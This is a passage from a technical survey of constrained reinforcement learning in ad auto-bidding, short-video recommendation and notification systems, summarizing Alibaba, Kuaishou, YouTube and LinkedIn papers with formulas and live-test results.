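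Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy under the new reward is also best under the old one if every day starts in the same state and each action always has the same effect. Ad markets do not meet the second condition. A reward based on the best past day can also overrate an action that was only lucky, because one unusually cheap day permanently raises its score.

The tests replayed logged auctions. On 2 billion impressions from ten days in January 2018, the program trained on seven days and bid for 500 campaigns on the other three. The measure was the share of the value that the best fixed λ, chosen in hindsight, would have won:

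| Method | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 52.6% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 79.1% |
| Simple budget smoothing | 80.7% |
| Alibaba's new method | 92.4% |

Budget smoothing, which needs no learning, multiplies λ by the share of the day left divided by the share of the budget left. A bidder with half the day and a quarter of its budget left therefore doubles λ, which halves its bids. This rule alone closes most of the gap between a fixed λ and the learned policy. Learning helped most when the starting λ was far too low. In the worst such group, the learned policy reached 87.8%, compared with 52.5% for smoothing. When the starting λ was less than 20% too low, the earlier reinforcement learning method was slightly better than the new one.

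In a separate comparison, the program reached 89.3% with the redesigned reward from RewardNet and 41.8% with the immediate reward. On a second, public dataset, the new method won 1,602 clicks against 1,536 for the earlier one, but it tended to do worse than the earlier one on campaigns where the click predictions were poor. The authors write that the system was already in use, but their results all come from logs, in which rival bidders cannot react.

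### One formula for several limits

An advertiser may also want to cap the average price of a click. If qᵢ is the predicted chance of a click and C is the cap, total spending must not exceed C times the expected clicks. With a multiplier μ for this limit, the derivation above gives

bid = (vᵢ + μCqᵢ) / (λ + μ).

The bid is now a weighted sum of the impression's value and the most the advertiser would pay for its expected clicks. *A Unified Solution to Constrained Bidding in Online Display Advertising* (He and colleagues at Alibaba, 2021) generalized this formula. Each further limit on a ratio of costs to results adds one more term, as *AIGB* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restates the result. An advertiser with a budget and m other limits therefore needs only m + 1 numbers, however many impressions there are, and a learning program can adjust them all during the day.

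*Unified Solution to Constrained Bidding in Online Display Advertising (USCB)*, a summary from Alibaba's advertising arm, Alimama Tech, reports that the system serves millions of advertisers on the shopping site Taobao. On three ad products, the system came closer to the hindsight optimum than fixed settings, a feedback controller or the 2018 method. The summary doesn't report a gain in live use or how often the system broke the limits.

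The program learned to bid in a simulated ad market, which exposed it to distribution shift in the real one. Guo and colleagues found that most advertisers using this system did not spend their full budgets, which they attribute to differences between the simulator and the real market. They were presenting a competing method and so had an interest in finding faults, but one would expect a policy trained on the wrong prices to leave budgets unspent.

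### Generating a plan for the whole day

The competing method, DiffBid, plans the day's bidding with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, instead of estimating the value of each adjustment. Guo and colleagues argue that errors in such estimates build up over a long day, and that the latest state leaves out useful information about what came before. Training adds random noise to logged days, each represented as a sequence of states, and the model learns to remove it, given a label for how much value the advertiser won that day. To bid, DiffBid starts from noise, fills in the part of the day that has already happened, and generates the rest under the label for the highest value. A second model calculates which bidding parameters would move the advertiser from the current state to the next one in the plan.

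DiffBid treats a limit as another label. For a cap on the cost per click, the model learns which logged days stayed under the cap and then generates a similar day. The limit is very soft, because no multiplier rises when the real day exceeds the cap. Guo and colleagues report that in offline tests DiffBid controlled breaches of the cap much better than IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method. *PRO-Bid*, a later paper by a rival team, reported much worse results for DiffBid in its benchmark.

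Imitating logged days also makes it hard to do better than the best of them. Mou and colleagues, also at Alibaba, therefore brought reward maximization back in AIGB-Pearl. One model learns from logs to predict the value of a planned day, and the planner learns to produce plans that score well. To limit distribution shift, the training penalizes plans that differ too much from the logs. Even so, on data held out from training, the scoring model ranked pairs of plans correctly only about 75% of the time.

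Newer systems differ mainly in how they handle the limits:

- *PRO-Bid* (2026) gives its model two running totals, the value still to win and the money it may still spend. In its tests, removing the second total raised the share of broken cost limits from 23% to 29%.
- *Bid2X* (2025), which ran on Taobao, predicts how spending would respond to different bids and picks the bid whose predicted cost is closest to the remaining budget. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) predicts value as well as cost and solves directly for a bid that meets both limits. If a limit fails, engineers can trace the failure to a specific prediction error.
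- *HOBA* (2026) has a language model set upper and lower bounds on bids every hour. A reinforcement learning program then chooses among several bidding methods every two minutes, and the software cuts off any bid outside the bounds. This is a hard limit on each bid, but the average cost of a purchase also depends on how many viewers buy.
- SWAG-Bid, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization*, judges the return over seven days. Many advertisers on AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site, sell so little in a day that a daily return is mostly noise. Each day's spending therefore counts toward seven overlapping weeks, and the system forecasts the coming days before it sets today's bids.

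### What the live tests measured

The results below come from the companies' own A/B tests. "Sales" means the value of goods sold through the ads. The results also cover *Expert-Guided Diffusion Planner for Auto-Bidding* (2025), which extends DiffBid; *AHBid* (2026), which spreads an advertiser's money over several channels; and BidFlow, a generative bidder that Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built at Kuaishou and present in *PlatformBid*.

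| System | Live test | Compared with | Gain | Change in limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBid (Guo and colleagues) | Alibaba, 8 days, February 2024 | IQL | sales +2.81%, spending −0.53% | not given |
| *Expert-Guided Diffusion Planner for Auto-Bidding* | 7 days, February 2025 | DiffBid | conversions +11.29%, revenue +12.35% | budget limit only |
| *AHBid* | 14 days, August 2025 | HiBid, an earlier system | return +13.57% | +4.13% |
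| AIGB-Pearl (Mou and colleagues) | Taobao, 22 days, 300,000 advertisers with a return target | DiffBid | sales +5.1%, spending +4.6% | not given |
| SWAG-Bid (Wu, Li and colleagues) | AliExpress, 21 days | existing system | sales +3.42%, spending +1.96% | +2.02 percentage points |
| BidFlow (Yang and colleagues) | Kuaishou live streams, 13 days | existing system | spending +0.30%, conversion measure +0.68% | not given |

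During December 2025, a major platform expanded the system described in *HOBA* from 5% of its ads to 20% and then to all of them. The paper reports consistent improvements at every stage, but the last stage had no control group because every ad used the new system.

The gains reported from IQL to DiffBid to its successors cannot be added together, because each test used different campaigns. The test with the 12.35% revenue gain, for instance, used a selected batch of the lowest-cost campaigns. In the AIGB-Pearl test, sales rose by 5.1%, but spending rose by 4.6%, so the return per yuan hardly changed (from 4.68 to 4.70). In a separate test with only budget limits, AIGB-Pearl raised sales by 3.4% over Alibaba's 2021 system while spending fell by 0.8%, which is better evidence of improved bidding.

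The SWAG-Bid test is the most informative about return targets because it measures the share of campaigns that met them. That share rose by 2.02 percentage points, but Wu, Li and colleagues do not give the starting level, so it could have risen from 50% to 52% or from 95% to 97%. They also report a 5.65% rise in return, although their sales and spending figures imply only about 1.4%. The larger figure is an average that counts every campaign equally, so small campaigns probably gained the most.

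In simulations, automated bidders often exceed their cost targets. On AuctionNet, a public benchmark from Alibaba, *PRO-Bid* exceeded its target cost per conversion in 23% of test runs. Seven other methods did so in 29% to 48% of runs, and DiffBid did in 73%. The method that won the most conversions exceeded the target in 48% of runs.

Those tests put one new bidder among rivals whose bids come from past data. When Yang and colleagues gave all 48 simulated advertisers the same method, breaches became more common for all five methods that appear in both sets of tests. IQL's breach rate, for example, rose from 29% to 48%. Different tuning may explain part of the increase, but an increase is plausible because bidders that all become more aggressive push up each other's prices. A company that tests a bidder on a tenth of its traffic may therefore underestimate how often the bidder will break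 limits after a full launch.

### The seller runs the bidder

The advertiser sets the budget and target return, but the platform that sells the ads controls the bidding. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding*, a 2020 paper by Li, Yang and colleagues, several of them at the Chinese search company Baidu, describes this arrangement. The advertiser submits a target and receives conversions and a bill, without seeing how the platform chooses its bids. She can check the bill against her budget and her own sales, but she can't easily check whether the same money could have bought more, because the platform holds the records of the auctions she lost. A platform can also adjust bids for its own purposes, as Meta does with housing ads to even out who sees them.

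Yang and colleagues at Kuaishou argue that where one company owns the ad space, runs the auction and bids for the advertisers, its bidding software should also serve the company's revenue. They add platform limits to the advertiser's own, such as a requirement that total revenue not fall below what an existing bidder would bring in. In simulations where conversions were rare, the bidders sometimes lowered their bids together. Advertisers would have paid less, but the researchers treat this as collusion that harms the platform, so they added a minimum price of 80% of the lowest winning price in the original data. This rule is part of their benchmark, and they do not say that Kuaishou's live auctions use it. Their live test counts higher spending by advertisers as an improvement.

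The platforms mainly argue that cheating advertisers would hurt their own business. Yang and colleagues say that broken limits erode advertisers' trust and the platform's long-term health, so their scoring penalizes bidders that exceed the target cost per conversion. It multiplies such a bidder's conversions by the square of the ratio of target cost to actual cost, so a 20% overrun cuts the score by 31%. This is a soft limit, since a bidder that wins 50% more conversions with a 20% overrun still scores higher than one that meets the target. Wu, Li and colleagues similarly argue that advertisers who see poor returns reduce or stop their spending. The same concern led to the seven-day window, which makes the measure less noisy but lets a good day offset a bad one.

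Li and colleagues study the opposite problem, advertisers who misstate their limits. In their example, an advertiser is willing to pay an average of 4 per conversion. If she states this limit truthfully, she wins one conversion at a price of 1. If she claims a limit above 5, she also wins a second at a price of 5, and her average of 3 is still within her true limit. They prove that, in their model, for advertisers to have no reason to lie, their average cost must exactly equal their stated limit, and their benefit must not fall as that limit rises. This makes honesty the best strategy, but it also means that the platform never delivers conversions at an average cost below the advertiser's stated limit.

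The live tests are somewhat reassuring, since DiffBid and AIGB-Pearl both raised sales while advertisers spent slightly less. But these tests compare one of the platform's bidders with another. A test against a bidder that worked only for the advertiser, using the same predictions in the same auctions, would show how much the platform's conflict of interest costs advertisers.

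## How do video feeds raise watch time without losing other user responses?

The stated goal of Kuaishou's video feed is to maximize watch time while keeping each secondary response, such as shares, comments or downloads, above a floor. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, the preprint of Kuaishou's 2023 paper, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) give a commercial reason for putting watch time first. Apps compete for users' scarce attention, whereas a user who shares a video on one app can still share on another. They conclude that a platform can tolerate losing a few shares or comments.

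### Why seconds drown out shares and comments

Every view produces some watch time, but most views produce nothing else. In KuaiRand, a public dataset of 68 million views from a short-video app, 1.61% of views led to a like, 0.24% to a comment and 0.048% to a "hate" response. If a system adds seconds and comments together, the comments barely affect what it learns. Raising a video's chance of a comment from 0.24% to 0.48% adds 0.0024 to its expected total, the same as 2.4 milliseconds of watch time.

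A larger weight on comments solves only part of the problem, because it also adds noise to the data the value function learns from. For a difference of 0.0024 comments per view to be worth one second of watch time, each comment has to count for about 417 seconds. Almost every view then adds nothing for comments, while two or three in a thousand add 417 seconds. This variation has a standard deviation of about 20 seconds per view, so detecting a one-second difference takes a great many views.

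The goals may also need different time horizons, but a single value function can have only one discount factor. In the preprint, Cai and colleagues report that a discount factor of 0.95 worked best for watch time in live experiments, while 0 worked best for shares, downloads and comments, which they call interactions. At 0, the system considers only the response to the current video.

Cai and colleagues therefore train a separate value function for each response. They tested this on one day of data from the platform, with a discount factor of 0.95 throughout. Adding the outputs of two separate value functions matched the actual session totals better than using one function trained on the sum of the responses. The correlation improved by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions. They consider 0.1% significant, but the gain is small, and the main evidence for the method is how its policies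 performed.

### Staying close to policies that seek other responses

Training has two stages. In stage one, each secondary response gets its own policy, which tries to maximize that response and ignores watch time. In stage two, the engineers train the watch-time policy and keep it close to the stage-one policies. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every video the same probability and grows as they move apart. At each round of training, the problem is:

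maximize E[A₁] over π, subject to KL(π ‖ πᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for every secondary response i.

A₁ is the watch-time advantage, meaning how much more watch time a choice brings than the critic expected. πᵢ is the stage-one policy for response i, and εᵢ is the greatest distance allowed from it. Give each limit a multiplier λᵢ and write Λ for the sum of the multipliers. The solution is then

π*(a|s) ∝ Π πᵢ(a|s)^(λᵢ/Λ) · exp(A₁(s, a)/Λ),

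where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. In words, start with a weighted geometric average of the probabilities that the stage-one policies give a video. Then raise that figure if the video brings more watch time than expected, and lower it if the video brings less. The smaller Λ is, the more watch time counts.

A geometric average favours videos that have a reasonable probability under every stage-one policy. With equal multipliers, a video with probabilities of 40% under one policy and 0.1% under another averages 2%, which is less than the 5% average of a video with 5% under both. An ordinary average would rank the first video higher, at 20% to 5%.

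The two-video feed from the first section shows what the multiplier does. Video A gives 60 seconds and 0.01 likes per view, and video B gives 40 seconds and 0.05 likes. Suppose the stage-one policy for likes shows B 80% of the time. The formula then shows A and B in the ratio 0.25 × exp(20/λ) to 1:

| λ | Share of views given to A | Seconds per view | Likes per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 44.7 | 0.041 |
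| 20 | 40% | 48.1 | 0.034 |
| 14.4 | 50% | 50.0 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 65% | 53.0 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 93% | 58.6 | 0.013 |

This improves on a fixed weight for likes, which made the best policy jump from all A to all B at one critical value. Here the mixture shifts gradually, so a frozen policy can keep a mix of A and B. But a floor of 0.03 likes per view requires λ to be at least 14.4, and the method doesn't include a search for that value.

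In practice the actor learns to approximate the formula from recorded views. It imitates past choices, giving more weight to those that the stage-one policies would also have been likely to make and that brought more watch time than expected.

### What happened to the floors

Kuaishou's problem statement includes floors on other user responses, but in the solution Cai and colleagues replace these with limits on distance. They then set the multipliers directly, so they never assign a number to the floors or the distances. The result is a soft limit with a fixed weight. A footnote in the preprint explains that learning a multiplier requires a stated constraint level to compare results against, which they found hard to specify in practice.

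Keeping a policy close to a share-seeking policy also doesn't guarantee enough shares, for instance if the share-seeking policy was not very good. The penalty for moving away from that policy can also apply to harmless changes, such as switching between two videos that people are equally likely to share.

All the secondary responses use the same multiplier. Cai and colleagues call this more practical for a production system but concede that separate values would perform better. Clicks, which happen in 38% of KuaiRand views, therefore get the same weight in the policy as comments, and an operator who cares more about comments can't give them more.

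Cai and colleagues also tested five multiplier values from 0.00001 to 0.1 on KuaiRand. As expected, watch time fell as the multiplier rose. Interactions were poor at the lowest setting, best at 0.0001, and worse again above that. They say only that limits that are too strong affect learning. One plausible reason is that a very large multiplier leaves just the average of the stage-one policies, which may serve none of their goals well if they recommend different videos. In the preprint's test on hotel reviews, which used a different version of the algorithm, most secondary scores kept improving as the multiplier rose. An operator therefore cannot assume that a stronger limit will better protect the secondary responses.

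### The offline comparison

For the main offline test, the team kept the 150 most-viewed videos in KuaiRand and estimated each policy's results by reweighting the logs. The table gives the change relative to a policy that imitates the logged recommendations. DeepFM is a standard supervised recommender. The two Lagrangian methods maximize a weighted sum of all responses; one uses a single value function and the other uses several.

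| Method | Watch time | Clicks | Likes | Comments | Hates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFM | +0.53% | +3.95% | +12.76% | +2.64% | −8.31% |
| Lagrangian, one value function | +1.70% | +3.23% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| Lagrangian, several value functions | +1.14% | +3.41% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | +4.35% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% |

The two-stage method did better than the others in this table on every response. The evidence for separate value functions is more mixed. Cai and colleagues point out that using them turned a 28% rise in hates into an 8% fall, but it also halved the gain in comments and reduced the gain in watch time.

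The offline results depend heavily on the measure used. In an appendix, the team repeated the comparison with discounted cumulative gain, which gives higher scores when well-received videos are near the top of a list. The two-stage method's gain in comments fell from 15.6% to 2.5%, and its gain in watch time fell to 0.39%, slightly below DeepFM's 0.41%. The Pareto method reduced hates by 57% on the first measure but increased them by 4% on the second. This instability is a reason to give the live test much more weight.

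### The live test

Kuaishou compared the methods with its existing ranker, a supervised model that predicts the sum of the responses. According to the preprint, 80% of users kept the existing ranker and each new policy got 5%. The paper's final figures are:

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian baseline | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
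| Stage one only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues treat changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as statistically significant. By that standard, the two-stage method raised watch time, shares and downloads without a significant loss of comments. The Lagrangian baseline also raised watch time but significantly reduced comments.

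The same thresholds weaken the paper's claim that the method significantly outperforms the baseline on every measure. The two differ by only 0.07 percentage points in watch time and 0.69 in comments. The method's clear advantage is in shares (about 4 points) and downloads (about 1.6). It got roughly the same watch time while losing far fewer of the other responses, which is still what a constrained system is supposed to do.

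The baseline is also weaker than its name suggests. The paper labels it as the learned-multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues, but the preprint describes the identical row as an ordinary actor-critic trained on a fixed weighted sum. The preprint also lists a separate version with two value functions, which raised watch time by 0.283% and reduced shares by 1.075%, but that version used a fixed multiplier too. So nobody tested the two-stage method on live users against a multiplier that adjusts itself to meet a floor.

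Cai and colleagues attribute the fall in comments to a natural trade-off with watch time. That may be part of the reason, since people who stop to write are not watching the next video. But the stage-one policy in the live test maximized a single signal that recorded whether the user shared, downloaded or commented, and it raised shares by 5% while comments stayed flat. Staying close to that policy was therefore unlikely to protect comments. A separate stage-one policy for comments, which the method allows, would have tested this explanation better.

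During training, the two-stage policy first improved interactions, then gradually lost a little of that gain in exchange for more watch time. The company put the method into full production, but the published comparison covers only one day.

### A single total at YouTube

YouTube's earlier system set no floors for other user responses. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes this system, which chooses among many millions of items. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method. It adjusts the policy directly, making each recorded recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The algorithm uses only this single reward, so any compromise between watch time and other responses has to be built into it.

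The main contribution was a way to learn from older recommenders' logs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the simulations that supported it. In the first simulation, ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new policy mostly shows the middle items and gives the best one less than 5% of views. The new policy finds the best item when the logs are reweighted as in the first section, by dividing by the old policy's probabilities.

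The second simulation covers pages that show several videos at once. One item is worth 10 points, another 9 and the rest 1. The standard correction puts nearly all the probability on the best item, whereas a version designed for two slots splits it roughly 60 to 40 between the top two. YouTube tested these changes live, one after another, and each improved system became the baseline for the next, so the gains cannot be added up. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on this approach by extending the correction over several steps of a session.

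### Rewarding users' return

Kuaishou has also tried making user retention the main goal, which is closer to the company's real interest than watch time. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a policy that sets eight weights between 0 and 4 at each request, one for each of eight predicted responses, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. A formula adds up the weighted predictions for every candidate video, and the user gets the six with the highest scores.

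To improve retention, the policy tries to minimize the time until the user next opens the app. This signal is hard to learn from because it arrives hours or days later and depends on weekends, news and habit as well as on the videos. The team therefore divides the actual return time by the predicted time, and trains separate policies for very active and less active users. A second value function covers immediate responses and a bonus for unfamiliar situations, which give the policy something to learn from in the meantime.

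The policy then weighs the two value functions equally. For the second one, the team simply adds seconds of watch time to the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. The two-stage paper, which has the same lead author, criticizes this practice. The team sets no minimum for any user response.

The live test gives much stronger evidence of lasting effects than the one-day test. The team randomly assigned users to the new policy or to a standard method that searches for good weights by trial and error, and followed them for more than 100 days. By then the new policy had raised the frequency of app opens by 0.45%, daily active users by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. The team considers gains of 0.1% in daily users and 0.01% in retention significant. Much of the improvement came between days 80 and 100, which a one-week test would have missed. The paper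 reports no live results for comments, shares or watch time, so it doesn't show whether users who returned more often also responded more.

### Generators and the scores that train them

Since 2025 Kuaishou has been replacing the stages of a conventional recommender with one large generative model, OneRec. A conventional recommender first retrieves hundreds or thousands of candidate videos and then ranks them with other models. OneRec instead generates the identifier of the next video, much as a language model generates words. Each identifier consists of three codes, ordered from coarse to fine. The model first learns to predict which videos users were shown, and reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to generate high-reward videos.

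*OneRec* (2025) reports a test on 1% of the main feed's traffic. Total watch time rose by 1.68%, compared with 1.21% for the same model without the final training on a reward model's preferences. Average watch time per video rose by more, 6.56%, so people probably watched about 4–5% fewer videos.

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) examines this side effect more directly, using a model whose only reward in training was the predicted chance that the user would watch a video. When the model generated 32 candidates, reinforcement learning raised its gain in watch time over the old system from 1.6% to 3.2%, but the fall in the number of videos viewed also grew, from 4.2% to 9.9%. The reward was not the only cause of this fall, since with 512 candidates the number of views fell by 15.5% without reinforcement learning and by 13.9% with it.

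In the real system, the engineers combine the goals in a neural network called P-Score, which predicts responses such as likes and long views and merges the predictions into one score that can differ from user to user. The report presents this as an improvement on hand-tuned formulas. It probably is, but people still set a weight for each response when they train the network. Training on P-Score raised watch time by 0.21% on the main app and 0.71% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, and slightly raised the number of videos viewed on both.

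One rule in the OneRec report does contain a threshold. OneRec tended to show more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's material. If the share of such videos exceeds a chosen level, the engineers multiply the videos' reward by a factor below one. This cut exposure to them by 9.59% while watch time stayed stable. The limit is soft because the factor is fixed and a video with a high enough score can still be shown.

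The live results for this and the later versions are below. Except for the last row, they come from the main Kuaishou feed.

| System | Compared with | Time in app | Comments | Views of new videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec, generator alone | conventional system | +0.01% | −1.56% | not given |
| OneRec, P-Score picks among its candidates | conventional system | +0.54% | +5.27% | not given |
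| OneRec-V2, about a quarter of requests | OneRec | +0.47% | +5.39% | not given |
| OneRec-V2, all requests | OneRec | +0.41% | +29.25% | −44.70% |
| Multi-Decoder OneRec, Kwai Brazil | OneRec with one decoder | +0.37% | +0.52% (devices) | +2.09% (new-content measure) |

The first two rows come from one-week tests on 5% of traffic. The report describes the generator alone as matching the conventional system. Time in the app did match, but likes fell by 2.0% and follows by 2.9%. Responses improved only when the reward model also chose among the finished candidates, so reinforcement learning had evidently not taught the generator everything that P-Score measures.

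### When users' reactions become the reward

A model trained on a learned score can also raise that score without serving users better. In the watch-only experiments, training the generator on its own latest outputs raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the gap to this problem, which it calls "slight reward hacking". *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) identifies the same problem in other generative recommenders and attributes it to ranking models scoring unfamiliar outputs unreliably. It adds that balancing the competing reward terms is a separate tuning problem. In a production test reported in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one balancing method improved some offline reward scores without significantly changing the main engagement measures.

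*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou's system rewards real user reactions. It compares the playing time of each view with the same user's history on videos of similar length, so long videos don't gain an advantage just from their length. The top quarter of views in each batch by this measure score +1, explicit dislikes score −1, and everything else scores 0. The reward no longer includes shares, comments or follows.

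Dislikes needed special treatment because they are rare and can destabilize training. The usual update pushes against a disliked video in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives it. When p is 0.001, this factor is 1,000, even though the probability is already close to zero. A new rule caps the factor at 1/(1 − p), which is about 1 in this case. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues, several of them from Kuaishou, found that this rule trained more stably than its rivals on public datasets, with competitive accuracy.

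The source of the training data mattered at least as much as the reward. When the model learned only from views produced by the conventional system, watch time rose by 1.05%, but comments fell by 5.0% and shares by 2.2%. When the training data also included views of the model's own recommendations, with the same reward, watch time rose by 0.65%, comments by 6.4% and shares by 3.4%. Distribution shift is a likely explanation, since only the second version could learn from users' reactions to the kinds of videos it recommends.

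Kuaishou also compared the playing-time reward with P-Score on the new model. The playing-time reward raised time in the app by 0.299% and comments by 0.9%, while P-Score raised them by 0.269% and 15.5%. A mixture of the two raised them by 0.283% and 8.8%. The differences in app time are well below the 0.1% that the company considers significant, so P-Score or the mixture looks like the better choice for a company that cares about comments. But the engineers used playing time alone in the main live test, to keep the system simple.

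That test ran for a week on 5% of traffic, and every user response in its results improved. But the new model answered only about a quarter of the requests in that group, while in a separate group with 1% of traffic it answered all of them. There, interactions rose by 10–31% across the two apps, but views of "cold-start" videos, which have little record yet, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The report calls this a critical challenge. Neither the reward nor the main results table included new videos, so the system could have passed the main test while sharply reducing their views.

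### Separate decoders and quotas

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's return to the idea of one model per goal. The system keeps a general decoder, the part of the network that generates video identifiers, and adds smaller specialized ones. In the live system, the specialized decoders cover watch time, shares and new videos. Each decoder gets a quota of the candidate list, and training for one goal cannot change the other decoders.

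Only the watch-time decoder uses reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the general decoder. As in the two-stage method, staying close was essential, because without the penalty the decoder often produced identifiers that matched no video and the quality of its candidates collapsed. A moderate penalty weight worked best. Reinforcement learning added little. With it, the combined candidate list from all the decoders captured 20.31% of users' later watch time, compared with 19.99% when the engineers simply trained the watch-time decoder on videos watched for at least 12 seconds.

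The specialist decoders are poor recommenders by themselves. The watch-time decoder's list contained 11.4% of the videos that users later liked, compared with 13.2% for the general decoder. The combined list reached 13.9%, so the benefit comes from reserving places for several goals. Reserving places this way may also guard against another problem. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can improve the top of a generated list while making the long list of candidates worse. The first OneRec report shows a milder version of this pattern. Reinforcement learning's benefit to time in the app shrank from 0.49 points with 32 candidates to 0.09 with 512.

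Wang and colleagues tested the full system for seven days on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, with 7.32% of devices in the test group and 14.64% in the control group. Besides the gains in the table, the number of users who returned after seven days and the number of devices that shared a video each rose by 0.19%. The 2.09% gain for new content is encouraging, but it comes from a different app and baseline, so it does not show that Kuaishou has reversed the 44.7% loss.

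*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) changes the goal without retraining the generator. It uses nearly the same formula as the two-stage method, multiplying the generator's probabilities by a term that grows with predicted reward, but only when the system picks a video. For the live test on Kuaishou's live-streaming service, the engineers chose clicks as the reward because follows and gifts were too rare to predict reliably.

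Quotas give an operator more direct control than reward weights do. They set a hard limit on how many candidates each goal contributes, and the operator can change them without retraining the general decoder. But quotas apply before the final ranking, so a decoder for new videos can fill every place reserved for it and still have few of its videos shown if the later ranking models score other videos higher.

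## How do platforms limit the notifications and ads a user receives?

O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Should I send this notification?* that a system counting only immediate responses will always send a notification, because the user might open it. Over time, however, people learn to ignore the notifications, switch them off or delete the app. Ads in a feed pose a similar problem, because each one earns money now but may make the user less likely to return.

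O'Brien and colleagues at Twitter measured the immediate gain from sending more notifications in a 33-day test on live users. One group received every notification up to a daily maximum. For the other group, the system held back notifications it predicted users were unlikely to open. The unfiltered group received 16.8% more notifications and had 0.41% more daily active users, but the share of notifications opened was 12% lower. These figures imply that total opens rose by only 2.8%, so users opened the extra notifications about a sixth as often as the usual ones.

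The later harm is harder to see in this test. The number of users who kept notifications switched on did not change significantly in any group. The lower open rate doesn't prove fatigue either, since adding weak notifications pulls down the average even if nobody's habits change. For ads, *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found clearer signs of harm on Meta's news feed. After a session with many ads, users viewed fewer ordinary posts and took longer to come back than after a session with few. But some users became more engaged when they saw more ads.

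### When LinkedIn sends a notification

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how LinkedIn times notifications that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Each user has a queue of these notifications, and every few hours a reinforcement learning policy either sends the top-ranked one or puts it back. Separate software sends or drops notifications that are about to expire, so the policy only partly controls how many a user receives.

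The state includes the number of unseen notifications on the app's badge, the length of the queue, the notifications sent in the past 24 hours, and the user's recent visits. The reward is a visit to LinkedIn before the next decision. A neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the discounted total of future visits for each action, and the policy picks the action with the higher estimate.

The previous system looked only at the near future. It sent a notification if

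[P(visit | send) − P(visit | don't send)] / P(visit | don't send) > τ.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.1. A user whose chance of visiting would rise from 10% to 12% gets the notification because the relative increase is 0.2, but a user whose chance would rise from 50% to 52% does not, because the relative increase is 0.04. Each time the model changed, engineers had to find τ through live tests that took one to three weeks.

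The new reward does not penalize notification volume, so the system learns to withhold a notification only if the data indicate that withholding it leads to more visits later. Yuan and colleagues trained the system on one week of data from a small share of users, with some decisions made at random so that the logs included both sending and withholding. These data would not record a user muting LinkedIn a month later, and the team acknowledges the one-week window as a limitation.

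Training on logs was also unreliable. In a simulation of the queue, the team trained 128 policies on the same data with different settings, and only 38 did better than the policy that had produced the data. The team therefore used reweighted logs to choose which policies to test live.

That test ran for a week. Sessions, which are visits at least 30 minutes apart, rose by 0.30% while LinkedIn sent 3.49% fewer notifications. Users unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often. Most of that drop reflects the lower volume, since unfollows per notification fell by only about 0.9%. LinkedIn then fully deployed the policy.

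### Pricing volume and distrusting rare actions

A second LinkedIn system also handles urgent notifications, such as an alert about a live video, which it drops if it doesn't send them. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put a price on volume here. The reward at each step is

r = w₁ × visits + w₂ × predicted chance of a click − w₃ × (1 if sent, 0 if not).

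In a hypothetical example, a platform scores each visit as 1 and each click as 0.2, and subtracts 0.03 for each notification it sends. A notification with a 10% chance of a click has an expected click value of 0.02, so it is worth sending only if it also adds at least 0.01 expected visits, now or later. The penalty is a soft limit with a fixed weight, so a user who responds often enough can receive any number of notifications.

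The penalty works only if the network estimates future visits accurately. Suppose the old system almost never sent notifications late at night, and the few it sent happened to be followed by visits. The network then overestimates the value of sending at night. Because training assumes that the system will next choose the action with the highest estimated value, the error also spreads to the estimates for earlier decisions.

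LinkedIn's guard against this is conservative Q-learning, which adds a term to the training loss:

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) for the actions in the logs.

Q(s, a) is again the estimated long-run reward of an action. The term lowers this estimate when the action's probability under the current estimates is higher than its frequency in the logs. If sending and not sending a notification look equally good, the first part of the term gives each a weight of 50%. If the platform sent a notification in 2% of such logged cases, the downward push on the estimate for sending is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, compared with 0.10 if it sent one in 40% of them. A rarely tried action therefore needs much stronger evidence before the policy prefers it.

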